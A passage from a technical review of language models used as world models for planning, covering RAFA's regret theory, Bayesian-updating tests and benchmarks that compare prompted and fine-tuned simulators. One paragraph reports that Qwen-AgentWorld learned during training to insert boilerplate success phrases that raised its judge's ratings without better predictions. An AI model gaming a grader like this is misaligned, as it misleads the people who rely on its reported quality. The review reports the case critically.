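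RAP's lookahead search has held up better than its use of the language model to predict each state. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning commits too early to moves that look good at the time. Their method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search, as RAP does, but in environments whose transitions are already known. With FLARE, the small model LLaMA-8B often outperformed GPT-4o using step-by-step reasoning. They also prove that in some environments, looking one step ahead finds the best plan, while any method that scores only the current step gets no reward. The proof assumes that the true transition function is known, so it does not extend to search over a language model's predictions.

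According to *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026), using language models as world models sacrifices soundness for flexibility. In their system, a language model writes the transition code and revises it after failed tests, and no person takes part in the conversation. Most of the models they tested produced fully accurate code in at least one of five attempts on each of five problems, including Blocksworld and PrOntoQA. The rules of all five problems fit in a short program, and none of the problems involves open-ended word problems like those in GSM8K.

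## Learning the environment within the prompt: RAFA

RAP plans entirely on the language model's own predictions, so if the model mixes up two blocks, nothing corrects it. An agent that acts in an environment can stack the blocks and see which one ends up on top. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, based their method, RAFA, on such checks. RAFA records what happened after each action and adds this record to the prompts for later predictions, while the model's weights stay fixed.

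Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent of this kind loses while still learning. The proof assumes that the language model updates its predictions by Bayes' rule, an assumption other researchers have since tested.

### Plan far ahead, act once

The RAFA agent plans ahead, takes only the first action of its plan, and then plans again from the new state. It stores the old state, the action, the reward and the new state in memory, which changes its later predictions. The language model has three roles, each with its own prompt. *Elite* proposes actions, *Model* predicts the next state, and *Critic* estimates how much reward will follow. If Elite proposes two actions per state and the agent looks three steps ahead, Model predicts 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, which form eight rollouts. Critic picks the best rollout, and the agent takes that rollout's first action. Liu and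 colleagues also describe a version with Monte Carlo tree search, in which Model samples several possible next states for each action.

The agent adds new feedback to its memory at once, but its prompts keep using an older copy until a *switching condition* is met. This keeps the plans from changing after every minor event. Liu and colleagues want the agent to switch when the feedback is significantly new, such as its first loss after a series of wins.

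Liu and colleagues present RAFA as filling a gap between existing methods. Tree of Thoughts and RAP look several steps ahead but get no feedback from an environment. Reflexion, an agent that writes notes on its failures, uses feedback, but they consider it short-sighted because it revises only the current action. AdaPlanner rewrites its whole plan but relies on handwritten programs to reject bad plans.

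### When the rules are part of what is unknown

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a *Bayesian adaptive* Markov decision process, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards, so it has to infer them as it acts. The robot in LLM-MCTS had a belief about where the apple was, and in this setting it would also need a belief about how the fridge works.

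Let θ stand for one possible set of rules and D for the memory. The agent starts with a prior P₀(θ), and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ|D) ∝ P₀(θ) · L(D|θ)

where L(D|θ) is the probability of the remembered events if θ is true. To predict the next state, the agent averages over the possible rules, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

p(s'|s,a,D) = Σ P(θ|D) · p(s'|s,a,θ)

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a fridge has a child lock. Without a lock, pulling the door opens it 95% of the time, because it sometimes jams. With a lock, pulling alone never opens it. If the robot presses a catch before pulling, the door opens 95% of the time, with or without a lock. The robot gets a reward of 1 for opening the door and loses 0.1 for each action.

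| | Probability of a lock | Predicted chance that pulling works | Score for pulling | Score for pressing the catch, then pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.755 | 0.750 |
| After one failed pull | 0.69 | 0.295 | 0.195 | 0.750 |

The robot pulls first because that plan scores slightly higher, but the door stays shut. Pulling always fails if the door is locked, and an unlocked door jams only one time in twenty. The probability of a lock therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69, and the robot now presses the catch.

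In RAFA, nobody supplies these numbers. When the robot pulls the door and it stays shut, RAFA records this in its memory, and the language model has to draw the right conclusion. If it does, the robot adapts without retraining and without anyone adding a sentence about the lock, so RAFA counts against the charge of inflexibility.

An ideal Bayesian agent would also value information, and might press the catch just to learn what it does. The basic version of RAFA plans as if its current average over the possible rules were correct, so it learns only from actions that already look worthwhile.

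### Regret and the square-root bound

*Regret* measures how much an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Let V*(s) be the expected future reward from state s under the best policy, and V^π(s) the expected future reward under policy π. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value, with γ between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the regret is

R(T) = E[ Σ ( V*(s_t) − V^{π_t}(s_t) ) ]

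where the sum runs over the states s_t that the agent visits, and π_t is its policy at step t. The E stands for an average over chance events and over the environments that the prior allows.

If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent never improves on average. If it grows like √T, the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T, so an agent that acts for 100 times as many steps loses a tenth as much per step. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind:

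R(T) = O( [ (κ + 1)·L·√(H·T) + ε·T + L·H ] / (1 − γ) )

L is a limit on the size of any value. H is the expected fall, over the T steps, in *entropy*, a measure of the agent's uncertainty about the rules. Pretraining helps because an agent that starts with good knowledge has less uncertainty to remove. ε is the planning error, and κ measures how poorly the agent's experience covers the situations that the best policy would meet. The O omits constant factors.

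Those factors matter for short experiments. With γ = 0.9, κ = 1, H = 1, no planning error and the remaining constant in the proof set to 1, the bound is about 57L√T + 98L. But values lie between −L and L, so no agent can have a regret above 2LT. The bound falls below that trivial limit only after about 900 steps.

Low regret also doesn't mean that the agent completes its task. If the robot breaks the only plate, the regret at that moment includes the loss. From then on, the formula compares the robot with the best policy for a home without a plate, so the robot can add little further regret even if it never completes a task that needs the plate.

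### How the proof works

The proof splits the regret at each step into the amount by which the planner overestimates its own policy and the amount by which the best policy's value exceeds the planner's estimate. Liu and colleagues show that both reduce to one-step prediction errors plus the planning error, all multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

They then link those errors to uncertainty. If the language model predicts the correct Bayesian average, its expected squared error for an action equals the variance of the prediction across the rules that are still plausible. That variance is at most 2L² times the *information gain*, the amount by which seeing the action's outcome would reduce the entropy. So if the model is likely to be badly wrong about an action, trying the action will reduce its uncertainty a lot. In the fridge example, the first pull could go wrong because the robot did not know about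 the lock, and the robot learned from the failure that a lock was likely.

The information gains from all the steps add up to at most H, because the agent cannot gain more information than it lacked at the start. This limits the sum of the squared errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T errors is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, which produces the √T in the theorem.

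The best policy may visit states that the agent avoids, and the factor κ accounts for the errors there. The agent plans with an old copy of its memory until it switches to a newer one. In the theorem, it switches each time the entropy has fallen by more than ln 2, or one bit, so it switches at most about 1 + H/ln 2 times. Each switch adds a limited amount to the regret.

### What the theorem assumes

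The most demanding assumption is *posterior alignment*. For any memory, state and action, the language model's probabilities for the next state and reward must equal those from Bayes' rule. Liu and colleagues also prove a version of the regret bound for a model that is only approximately aligned. This bound has an extra term that grows in proportion to T, so even a small constant error eventually dominates. For example, 0.01T overtakes √T after 10,000 steps.

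The extra term shrinks as the pretraining data grow, but only if the data are independent records of an agent acting in environments drawn from the same prior, and cover the situations that RAFA will meet. Language models train mostly on text that people wrote for other purposes, so we can't use this result to estimate how large the error is for GPT-4.

The planner must also be close to optimal for the predicted rules, in every state and for every action. The planning error adds εT/(1 − γ) to the regret, so ε has to shrink like 1/√T to preserve the bound. Liu and colleagues prove that *value iteration*, which works backward from a fixed horizon, can reach any chosen ε with a long enough horizon. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 1% of L, their formula requires a horizon of 45 steps. Their household experiments used a search depth of 2, which can be enough only if Critic accurately estimates the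 value of everything that comes later.

Another assumption limits how far the expected information from an action can fall before the agent switches to its newer memory, and the fridge example violates it. With only two possibilities, lock or no lock, the entropy never exceeds one bit, so it can't fall by more than one bit, as a switch requires. The robot would keep pulling the door while evidence of the lock piled up in its memory. The first failure raises the entropy, from 0.33 to 0.62 in natural units, because the robot becomes less sure. The experiments avoid this problem by using simpler conditions, such as switching after an unexpected result.

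The theorem also needs κ to be finite. A robot that wrongly believes a cupboard is empty may never open it, so the mistake can persist even if the robot perfectly predicts the results of everything it does try. Liu and colleagues offer two variants that don't need this assumption. One adds a bonus for actions with high expected information gain, and the other plans with one set of rules drawn at random from the posterior. He et al. (2024), in *From Words to Actions*, use a simpler remedy in a related theory, where the agent occasionally explores at random. They prove that regret then grows more slowly than T, provided the pretraining error is small.

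Finally, the theorem applies only if the rules stay the same. If someone fits the lock halfway through, the memory will contain many successful pulls that no longer count as evidence.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Liu and colleagues support posterior alignment with three small tests in which predictions improved with more examples in the prompt. In one, GPT-4 had to choose among 100 options, one of which revealed the number of the best option. Six examples were enough for it to learn to use this clue. These tests show that the model learns from its context, but a learner can improve with more data without following Bayes' rule.

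Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran a stricter test. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If it first makes up more flips and adds them to its prompt, its prediction should stay the same on average, because invented flips contain no new information about the coin. Most of the models they tested, which included Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, roughly met this condition with 25 invented flips, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 invented flips, the models violated it more often. RAFA's planner also builds on outcomes the model has made up, so similar drift could affect its longer rollouts.

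Other coin-flip experiments were more favourable. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule once they had seen enough flips, and that most errors came from poor starting beliefs. Poor starting beliefs would still hurt RAFA, because its main attraction is that it needs little feedback, and an agent that gets only a few attempts depends heavily on the beliefs it starts with. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently.

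The most informative test is *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which gave models a fictional science problem with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated the prior and how likely each result was for each class, and the model had to work out the posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model was far from the correct posterior. When the models also chose the experiments, the probability they finally gave the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent's performance.

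In a harder version, the probabilities had no simple formula. Without a way to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent.

These results make posterior alignment more plausible for current models than for the ones in RAFA's experiments, but only for the step of combining possible rules and their probabilities. Filbry and colleagues put the rules linking causes to results in the prompt. A household robot has no such list, so the language model would also have to supply the possible rules and their probabilities.

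RAFA's predictions may also be inconsistent with each other, because they come from many separate calls. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers broke basic laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and law. The stronger models made few such errors when asked in a single conversation. RAFA's prompts share a memory, but this may not be enough to keep the predictions consistent.

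### The experiments

Testing the theorem directly would require plotting regret over many steps in an environment with a known best policy, and comparing the language model's predictions with the exact posterior. Liu and colleagues instead measured success or game scores over a small number of attempts in four environments.

| Environment | Language model | Test set | When new feedback entered the prompts |
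|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 | 100 puzzles, up to 20 trials each | After an unexpected reward |
| ALFWorld | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 134 household tasks | After 20 failed steps |
| Blocksworld | Vicuna, 13 or 33 billion parameters | 57 four-move and 114 six-move puzzles | Not specified |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | GPT-4 | Repeated games against GPT-4 | After a wrong prediction |

In the **Game of 24**, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, as in (11 − 5) × 8 / 2. The puzzles were relatively hard, judged by how long people take to solve them. Breadth is the number of candidates the search keeps at each step.

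| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RAFA, breadth 2 | 93% | 46% |
| RAFA, breadth 1 | 89% | 29% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 2 | 81% | 17% |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 1 | 73% | 10% |
| Reflexion | 21% | 16% |

RAFA uses Tree of Thoughts as its planner here, so the difference between their scores is a good measure of what feedback adds. Tree of Thoughts also got 20 tries and passed if any of them was right, so the comparison is fair to it. The GPT-3.5 scores come from a more lenient test that accepted correct steps without a correct final formula.

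A common mistake was using the same number twice. The environment rejected the step, Critic labelled it impossible, and later prompts included that note. The model already had the rules, so the feedback mostly prompted it to follow them. The agent also replanned only after a rejected step, which differs from the loop in the theorem.

In ALFWorld, RAFA completed 133 of the 134 tasks, compared with 124 for Reflexion, 123 for AdaPlanner and 83 for ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions but doesn't search. AdaPlanner did better in the first episode, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its handwritten programs. RAFA's lead was clearest on tasks with two objects, where it succeeded every time and AdaPlanner succeeded 47% of the time. RAFA also did better when it searched two steps deep with two candidates than when it used only one step or one candidate. The difference was especially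 large in the first episode, so planning helped even before RAFA had feedback from a failed attempt.

But the feedback between episodes went to Critic, not to the world model. Full records were too long for the prompt, so Model saw only the current episode. After a failure, GPT-4 wrote a summary for Critic's prompt. In one case, Critic had counted picking up a knife as a third of the task of cooling a tomato, and the summary corrected this for the next attempt. The correction helped the agent judge its progress but did not change Model's prediction of what happens when a robot picks up a knife. RAFA's best-known result, which WALL-E later used for comparison, is therefore weak evidence that a language model can learn an environment's transitions from its prompt.

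In Blocksworld, RAFA used the same prompts and scoring as RAP but added feedback from real attempts. On four-move puzzles, the smaller Vicuna model exceeded a 50% success rate and the larger one 80% within eight learning steps. On six-move puzzles, the smaller model exceeded 40% and the larger one 50% within 20 learning steps. Both models did better with RAFA than with RAP or chain-of-thought prompting.

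Liu and colleagues saw Vicuna predict wrong block arrangements during planning, and they credit feedback from the environment with reducing the effect of these errors. But RAP had no access to the environment, so the comparison with it mainly shows that being allowed to try again helps. An agent could also improve by avoiding plans that have failed, without predicting block movements any better.

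In Tic-Tac-Toe, RAFA played second, as O, and treated its opponent as part of the environment. The model had to predict the board after each move and the opponent's reply. Whenever a prediction was wrong, RAFA added the true outcome to the next prompts.

| Player O | O wins | X wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 10% | 90% |
| RAFA, first game | 10% | 90% |
| RAFA, fifth game | 50% | 50% |
| RAFA, seventh game | 100% | 0% |

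Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so RAFA can win every game only because its opponent makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues observed that it learned to exploit GPT-4's weaknesses. The opponent's habits are part of the environment that RAFA isn't told about, so Tic-Tac-Toe comes closer than the other three tests to the learning that the theorem describes. The sample is small, however. The score curves average 10 simulations, and seven games are far too few to distinguish √T growth from other patterns. Liu and colleagues also reported scores, not how often Model predicted the opponent's reply correctly. A falling error rate would have been more direct evidence that the language model was learning the environment, since an agent can also win more often by repeating moves that worked before.

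## Prompted and fine-tuned models on the same prediction tests

Most of the experiments so far scored an agent's success. Since 2024, researchers have also tested the language model's predictions directly, by giving it a state and an action and comparing its answer with what happened in the environment. Some of these studies test prompted and fine-tuned models on the same cases, which shows how much training on recorded transitions adds to what a model has already learned from text.

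### Four measures of a world model

| Measure | What the model works from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| One-step accuracy | The true history and one new action | The predicted next state matches the true one |
| Rollout consistency | Its own earlier predictions and each new action | A plan that works in the simulated environment also works in the true one |
| Transfer | Homes, tasks or agents missing from its training | The scores hold up |
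| Benefit to an agent | Whatever the agent asks about | The agent completes more tasks than it would without the model |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A one-step test starts every question from the true state, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a rollout.

Mistakes also differ in how much they matter. A model that lists the fridge's contents in the wrong order fails an exact comparison, but the robot still finds the apple. A model that is wrong only about the child lock would score close to 100%, yet every plan that involves opening the fridge would fail.

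Even a perfect prediction of the next observation may not help an agent choose an action. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) points out that the information behind a good decision can be sparse, implicit or spread over many earlier transitions. When a robot picks up a key, the next observation may show only that it now holds the key, but the plan depends on which door the key opens.

Replacing the language model with the environment itself can show how much wrong predictions hurt an agent's performance. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) includes such an oracle alongside its prompted and fine-tuned models. Few of the other experiments include one, so it is often unclear whether an agent that performs poorly needs better predictions or better judgement.

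### GPT-4 as a simulator of text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual baseline for prompted models. The team collected 76,369 transitions from 31 text games, each built around a piece of common sense or elementary science, and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. Each state was a structured list of objects and their properties, such as a cup's contents or the temperature of a bath. The prompt included one or two example transitions and, in most versions, the game's rules.

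Wang and colleagues separated transitions that change something from those that change nothing. They also separated the direct result of an action from what the environment then does by itself. For example, the direct result of turning on a tap is that the tap is on, and the environment then fills the cup underneath. The table shows GPT-4's best score across the prompts in each case.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Something changes | Nothing changes |
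|---|---|---|
| The direct result of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| What the environment does next | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both in one prediction | 59.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 was worse at predicting the environment's own changes, such as a cup filling under a running tap, than the direct effects of an action, such as turning the tap on. This is the ramification problem, which also affected the cooking system of Xie and colleagues. GPT-4 found it especially hard to predict properties that needed arithmetic or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it tended to focus on the action and omit the environment's own changes.

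The written rules helped a lot. Without them, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 24.4% of the changes that the environment makes by itself. Rules that a language model had written from the game's code worked about as well as rules from a human expert.

In a small comparison on cases from five games, four of the paper's authors scored 80% and GPT-4 scored 49%. The gap would probably be smaller across all the games, because the team picked the five where GPT-4 did worst and sampled the cases so that it would get about half of them right.

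Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on single steps, always starting from the true state. It was right on 59.9% of steps that change the state, and from this they calculated that it would have a 0.6% chance of getting ten such steps in a row right if its errors were independent. Zidan and colleagues repeat the 0.6% figure in their survey as though it had been observed.

### A small trained model on the same games

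A year later, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same games. They first fine-tuned it on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several predictions for one transition and a program compares each with the true next state. Training makes a prediction more likely in proportion to

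(R − mean) / standard deviation

where R is that prediction's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose two of eight predictions are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that transition.

| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
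|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 11.98% | 0.08% | 7.11% |
| After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 38.88% | 24.21% | 32.87% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

The trained model almost matches GPT-4 overall, but the overall score is misleading. Judging from the figures, nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, so a program that always returned the old state would score about 59%. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the small model's accuracy on cases where nothing changes, but raised its accuracy on real changes by less than ten points.

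GPT-4's row also comes from a prompt that asked only for the differences between states. When asked for the full state, it got 59.9% of the changes right. Prompted GPT-4 therefore leads by 18 to 26 points on the transitions that matter most to a planner. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to their small model's limited capacity, which is plausible because GPT-4 is far larger.

### Five environments and tens of thousands of attempts

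The broadest comparison is *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on records of what happened when GPT-4o acted in text environments. They used 40,000 attempts each from ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory with about 200 materials) and TextWorld (a collection of text adventures), and 70,000 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). For StableToolBench, which imitates more than 10,000 software tools, they used 160,000 existing pairs of requests and responses.

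Unlike E2WM's example stories, the records include failed attempts, so the models also learned what happens when an action does not work.

A prediction counted as correct only if its text matched the true response exactly and it also judged correctly whether the task was complete.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 99.9% | 22.8 |
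| SciWorld | 73.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 98.6% | 25.5 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 70.6% | 21.5 |
| WebShop | 71.2% (GPT-4o) | 79.1% | 7.8 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% (every model) | 48.9% | 48.9 |

Claude's scores come from prompts with three worked examples, and GPT-4o's score comes from prompts with ten. After fine-tuning, Llama scores within two points of Qwen on every test.

In ALFWorld, Claude makes an error on almost one step in four, and the fine-tuned model on about one in 770. If errors were independent, the fine-tuned model would get ten steps in a row exactly right 98.7% of the time, and Claude 7% of the time.

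Adding more examples to the prompt did not close the gap with fine-tuned models. GPT-4o's accuracy in ALFWorld rose from 44% without examples to 64% with ten, and was still 64% with fifty. Its WebShop score peaked at ten examples and then fell by about five points, so the 71.2% in the table may be partly luck. The team tested these long prompts only with GPT-4o. A fairer comparison would let the prompted model draw on the same records used for fine-tuning. *How To Train Your World Model* tests a version of this in which the prompt includes the five recorded transitions most similar to the current state and action.

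The number of records a model needs depends on the environment. Accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 attempts in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, where even a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of the rules. In WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000 attempts, and in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 examples. Increasing model size also helped more in these two environments.

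The ALFWorld test leaves out the hard task of guessing what is inside closed containers, which LLM-MCTS had to do. The team gives the world model a list of everything in the home, including the contents of each closed cabinet and drawer, so when the agent opens the fridge, the model can look up what is inside. The 99.9% therefore measures how well the model applies the rules and keeps the list up to date.

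### How much of the gap is wording

Under exact matching, a model scores higher if it knows how a game phrases its responses. In one TextWorld example, the game describes a door with "it is what it is, a wooden door", and the fine-tuned model predicts that the door "looks well-built". The test counts this as an error, though the difference would not affect any plan.

Prompted models probably lose more points this way, because they have seen only a few of the game's responses. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 13% in SciWorld, far below the 41% of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Three example transitions raised GPT-5's score to 49%. Three transitions can't teach a model much science, so most of the gain probably came from learning the format.

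The team also reports BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of two texts. This measure narrows the gap between the best prompted model and the fine-tuned Qwen to about two points in TextWorld (92.0 against 94.2), but a gap of nearly ten points remains in ALFWorld. Exact matching makes the prompted models look worse than they are, while BERTScore makes them look better because it stays high even when a prediction names the wrong product or fills a field with invented data.

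Some wording requirements are real rules of the environment. In ALFWorld, if an agent next to a bed types "pick up pillow 1", nothing happens, because the game accepts only "take pillow 1 from bed 1". Someone relying on common sense would predict that the agent is now holding the pillow. The fine-tuned model has learned that a similar command, "Take pillow 1", does nothing. Knowing this helps a planner in ALFWorld but wouldn't help a robot in a real bedroom.

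*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model by rewarding predictions that match the next state in meaning, even if the wording differs. In ALFWorld, the trained model leaves out the item numbers that an exact match would require.

In StableToolBench, models often lack the data they need to predict a tool's response. Given a request for the identification codes of Japanese banks, the fine-tuned model returned four banks with codes such as 12345678, none of them in the part of the true list that the paper prints. The model had learned the format of the tool's responses, but it could not infer the database's contents from that format. Fine-tuning still raised the score from at most 14% to 79% on a more lenient measure, the word overlap between the predicted and true responses.

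### Ten million records of computer use

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the same approach at a much larger scale. Its two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, learned from more than ten million recorded interactions in seven domains: software tools, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The models receive screens as text descriptions, not as images.

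The first of three training stages extends the model's original training with these records and texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. The team mostly ignores tool responses that just repeat the input, because the model would learn little from them. It also removes steps where a screen did not change, because they would train the model to copy the previous state, a shortcut that would score 59% on the text games.

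In the second stage, the model learns from 7,094 examples to reason about an action before predicting its result. The third stage is reinforcement learning on about 92,000 records. Another language model rates each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and for some of the data a program also checks whether the answer is right. The ratings count nine times as much as the program's check.

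The model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its ratings without making the predictions any better. The team responded by using the program's checks and giving the rating model stricter instructions.

To compare models, the team built its own test, AgentWorldBench, from 2,170 real interactions between AI agents and computer environments. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the true response and rates it on the same five criteria. It requires an exact match only for details that a model could predict exactly, such as the contents of a file that the agent wrote earlier. For a process number or a timestamp, it accepts any plausible value. This avoids much of the wording problem. The scores run from 0 to 100, but they are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions.

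| Domain | Best prompted model | Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion | Same model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 70.10 (GPT-5.4) | 68.24 | 68.31 |
| Web search | 37.26 (GPT-5.4) | 37.82 | 30.81 |
| Terminal | 59.18 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 57.73 | 55.30 |
| Software engineering | 66.29 (GPT-5.4) | 68.49 | 64.44 |
| Phone, web and desktop screens | 61.12 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 59.69 | 54.77 |
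| Average of all seven domains | 58.25 (GPT-5.4) | 58.71 | 54.74 |

The trained model has the highest overall score, by less than half a point. It leads in search and software engineering but trails the best prompted model on terminal, tool-use and screen tasks. Training added four points to the large model's average and almost nine to the small model's, which rose from 47.73 to 56.39.

The team that built Qwen-AgentWorld also built the benchmark, and its reinforcement learning rewarded the model for high ratings on the benchmark's five criteria. GPT-5.4 and Claude were not trained toward those criteria, which could easily give Qwen-AgentWorld a half-point advantage. The team did keep the sources of its training data and test questions separate. Three different rating models also ranked the competitors almost identically, so the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-5.2. But this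 agreement doesn't remove the advantage Qwen-AgentWorld gained from its training.

### Whether whole rollouts hold together

*From Word to World* also tested complete rollouts. An agent tries to finish a task while the fine-tuned model plays the part of the environment, and the team then replays the agent's actions in the true environment. The consistency ratio is

success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of an agent acting in the true environment

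GPT-4o, for example, completes 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it works in the real shop. When it works in the world model's imitation and its actions are then replayed in the real shop, they succeed 16.5% of the time, or 0.56 times the first rate. The table gives the averages for seven agents, with Qwen2.5-7B as the world model.

| Environment | One-step accuracy | Success in the true environment | Success on replay | Ratio |
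|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

One-step accuracy can be a poor guide to rollout reliability. The model predicts WebShop's responses more accurately than TextWorld's, but its WebShop rollouts are much less reliable. Many of its TextWorld errors are harmless changes of wording. TextWorld tasks are also easy to complete with a poor world model, because the instructions can spell out nearly every step (open the trunk, take the key, unlock the door, go east) and an agent that follows them hardly needs to read the responses.

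In WebShop, the model's errors hinder the agent. In about 10% of cases, the model cuts off the list of buttons that the agent can click, and in about 5% it breaks down into repeated text during long rollouts. It also has to make up search results because it has no access to the catalogue. Starting the rollouts with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the model could simulate browsing and buying well enough when it had those results.

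The ratio is a rough measure. It compares two totals, so it can be high even if the agent solves different tasks in the two settings. It can also be high when the agent solves few tasks, as in ALFWorld, where GPT-4o-mini has a perfect ratio of 1.00 but completes only 7.7% of the tasks in each setting.

The team ran rollouts only with the fine-tuned models. Claude's 77% single-step accuracy in ALFWorld suggests that it would lose track sooner than they did, but the TextWorld results show that single-step accuracy may not predict rollout performance. These results don't establish a margin between prompting and fine-tuning.

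### New homes and unfamiliar agents

The same paper tested transfer in ALFWorld, first with new layouts of familiar kinds of room and then with kinds of room or layouts missing from the training data. Qwen's consistency ratio was 0.94 in the first test and 0.96 in the second, about the same as in familiar homes, so the model had clearly not memorised particular rooms.

But the world model still received a full list of each new home's contents, and the rules were the same in every home. Fridges opened, knives sliced and the game rejected the same commands. The test shows that the model can apply known rules to a new arrangement of objects, but not whether it can predict what happens when a rule changes, such as when someone fits a child lock to a fridge. That kind of change matters most for flexibility.

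Changing the agent caused more trouble. The training records came from GPT-4o, and the rollouts were least reliable with the weak GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio was about 0.7 in SciWorld and TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. A weak agent does things that GPT-4o would not, such as wandering off or repeating a useless action, so the training records contain few examples of what happens next. This is a problem for planning, because a search tries unusual actions by design.

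To widen the coverage, the team trained a SciWorld model on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents instead of 4,000 from GPT-4o. For four other agents that supplied no training data, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but its success rate on replay rose only from 6% to 10% of about 200 tasks, or roughly eight more tasks. The ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The experiment provides only modest support for broadening the training data, though the idea is sensible.

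To test transfer between domains, the Qwen team applied reinforcement learning to a 35-billion-parameter model using only terminal records. The model's terminal score rose by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose in three domains that this training left out, by 11.8 points in search, 11.5 in software engineering and 5.0 in tool use. The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions.

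That may be part of the explanation, but the gains appeared within the first ten steps of training, which is very quick for learning how search engines behave from terminal records. It seems at least as likely that the model was learning how to answer this kind of question, including what earns a high rating on the five criteria. That skill would transfer to any domain that uses the same criteria.

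### What agents gain from better predictions

In Wu and colleagues' web experiment, one language model proposed several clicks, their trained world model predicted how each would change the page, and a third model rated the predicted results. Reinforcement learning raised the world model's F1 score for predicting changes (an average of precision and recall) from 49.9% to 65.1%, but the agent's success rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%. Better predictions can't help if none of the proposed clicks is any good, or if the rating model gives the wrong page the highest rating.

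In WebShop, the agent can't undo a purchase, and buying anything ends the attempt. *From Word to World* had the fine-tuned model predict the outcome of each purchase first, and the agent went ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to ten such checks per task, all seven agents improved. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%.

On 200 test tasks, GPT-4o's gain is about 11 more correct purchases and GPT-5's about five, so any one of the smaller gains could be chance. The improvement in all seven results is better evidence that checking helps. More checking was not always better. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also allowed 50 checks, which reduced GPT-5's gain to half a point and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to one point, although GPT-4o continued to improve. Each rejected purchase sends the agent back to browse, and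 the longer an attempt gets, the less it resembles those in the training data. The team did not try a prompted model as the checker, so it is unclear whether the benefit depends on fine-tuning.

An agent can also train inside the world model. In SciWorld, an agent fine-tuned on 1,000 successful attempts from the world model did as well as one fine-tuned on 1,000 from the true environment, even though the world model's own predictions determined which of its attempts counted as successful.

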